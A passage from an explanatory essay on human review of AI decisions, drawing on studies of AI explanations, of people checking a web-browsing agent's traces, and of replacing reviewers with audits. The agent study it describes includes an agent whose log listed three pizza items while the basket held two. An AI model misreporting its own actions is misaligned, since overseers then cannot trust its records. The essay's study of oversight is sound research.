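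In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. The AI's explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. At that rate, explanations improve average accuracy unless they lower it by more than 17 points in the cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore adopt a feature that made its doctors worse at catching the AI's errors.

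*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI-written explanation along with the AI's answer recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. Overall accuracy was also higher with the explanation, at 72.5% compared with 48.5%.

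An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation, so the reader can spot a bad argument. A screener can't test a confident paragraph about a health project's prospects in the same way. The LSAT figures also imply that the AI was wrong on 40% of questions, which gave participants good reason to look for mistakes. The comparison suggests that an explanation in the benefits office should point to something the reviewer can check. "Income on page five is 100 times last year's" would send her straight to the comma, while a fluent account of why the claimant seems dishonest would probably distract her from it.

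### A faster interface that left accuracy almost unchanged

Better displays can disappoint in a similar way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing AI agent. The agent provides a trace, which is a record of its plan, its actions and its stated reasons for them. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people worked with the agent on everyday tasks. When they calculated what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, they got ten of 12 attempts wrong. One participant ordering a pizza read and believed a log that listed three items, although the shopping basket contained only two.

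The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the trace. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary of what the task required and how the agent had met each requirement. When people accepted a wrong answer, it was often because the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". The agent could search sensible websites in a sensible order and still choose tickets for the wrong day.

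The final interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and saving time is valuable in itself. In an office, though, the combination could be harmful, because a manager who sees reviewers working faster and feeling surer might raise the quota from 100 files to 130, using up the time the interface had saved. An organisation should measure how many errors reviewers catch, for example by seeding files with known errors, before it gives faster reviewers more work.

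### When to abolish the role

Some oversight roles can't be repaired. An AI agent may act too fast for anyone to follow, or the reviewer may have no way of getting data the system hasn't already used. In other cases the organisation could repair the role but won't pay for it. Keeping the reviewer in either case gives the false reassurance that Green warned about and may discourage the organisation from looking for a better safeguard.

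An office may lose very little by replacing a benefits reviewer who overrides three random files a day, because she catches only one error about every 11 days. If the office used her seven and a half hours for audits instead, someone could examine 30 random files a day for 15 minutes each. At a catch rate of 85%, that would find about three errors every four days. If the office held decisions until the audit was over, it could correct those errors before any claimant lost money.

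Automated checks could catch the known faults. A rule that stops any file with a blank address field works as well on the hundredth file as on the first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest such checks for properties that require no judgement, as a supplement to human review. The office could also give claimants two weeks' notice before it stops a payment. Claimants have the strongest motive to find an error and know their own income, though someone who is ill or can't understand the letter may not reply in time.

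Automated checks catch only the errors that someone foresaw. A person who reads a letter from a claimant's doctor may notice a problem that no programmer imagined. Audits find some unforeseen errors, but if they come after the decision, they help only future claimants. That may be acceptable for a payment that the office can restore, but not for an arrest. Organisations may also abolish the reviewer's job, keep the savings and never carry out the audits, so the new checks and audits should be working before the reviewer leaves.

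The GDPR and, later, the AI Act also limit the choice, but neither justifies keeping a sham review role, because a reviewer who can't influence the decision may not satisfy either law.

An organisation could also stop using the AI instead of abolishing the reviewer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task, and to avoid it if it doesn't. Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require an agency to answer that question publicly before it started using the algorithm. The choice should depend on the consequences of an uncaught error. If errors are easy to reverse and audits find them quickly, the organisation can let the system decide without a reviewer. If an error could make someone lose her home or her freedom, and no reviewer can catch it in time, the organisation should remove the system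 and have a caseworker decide.
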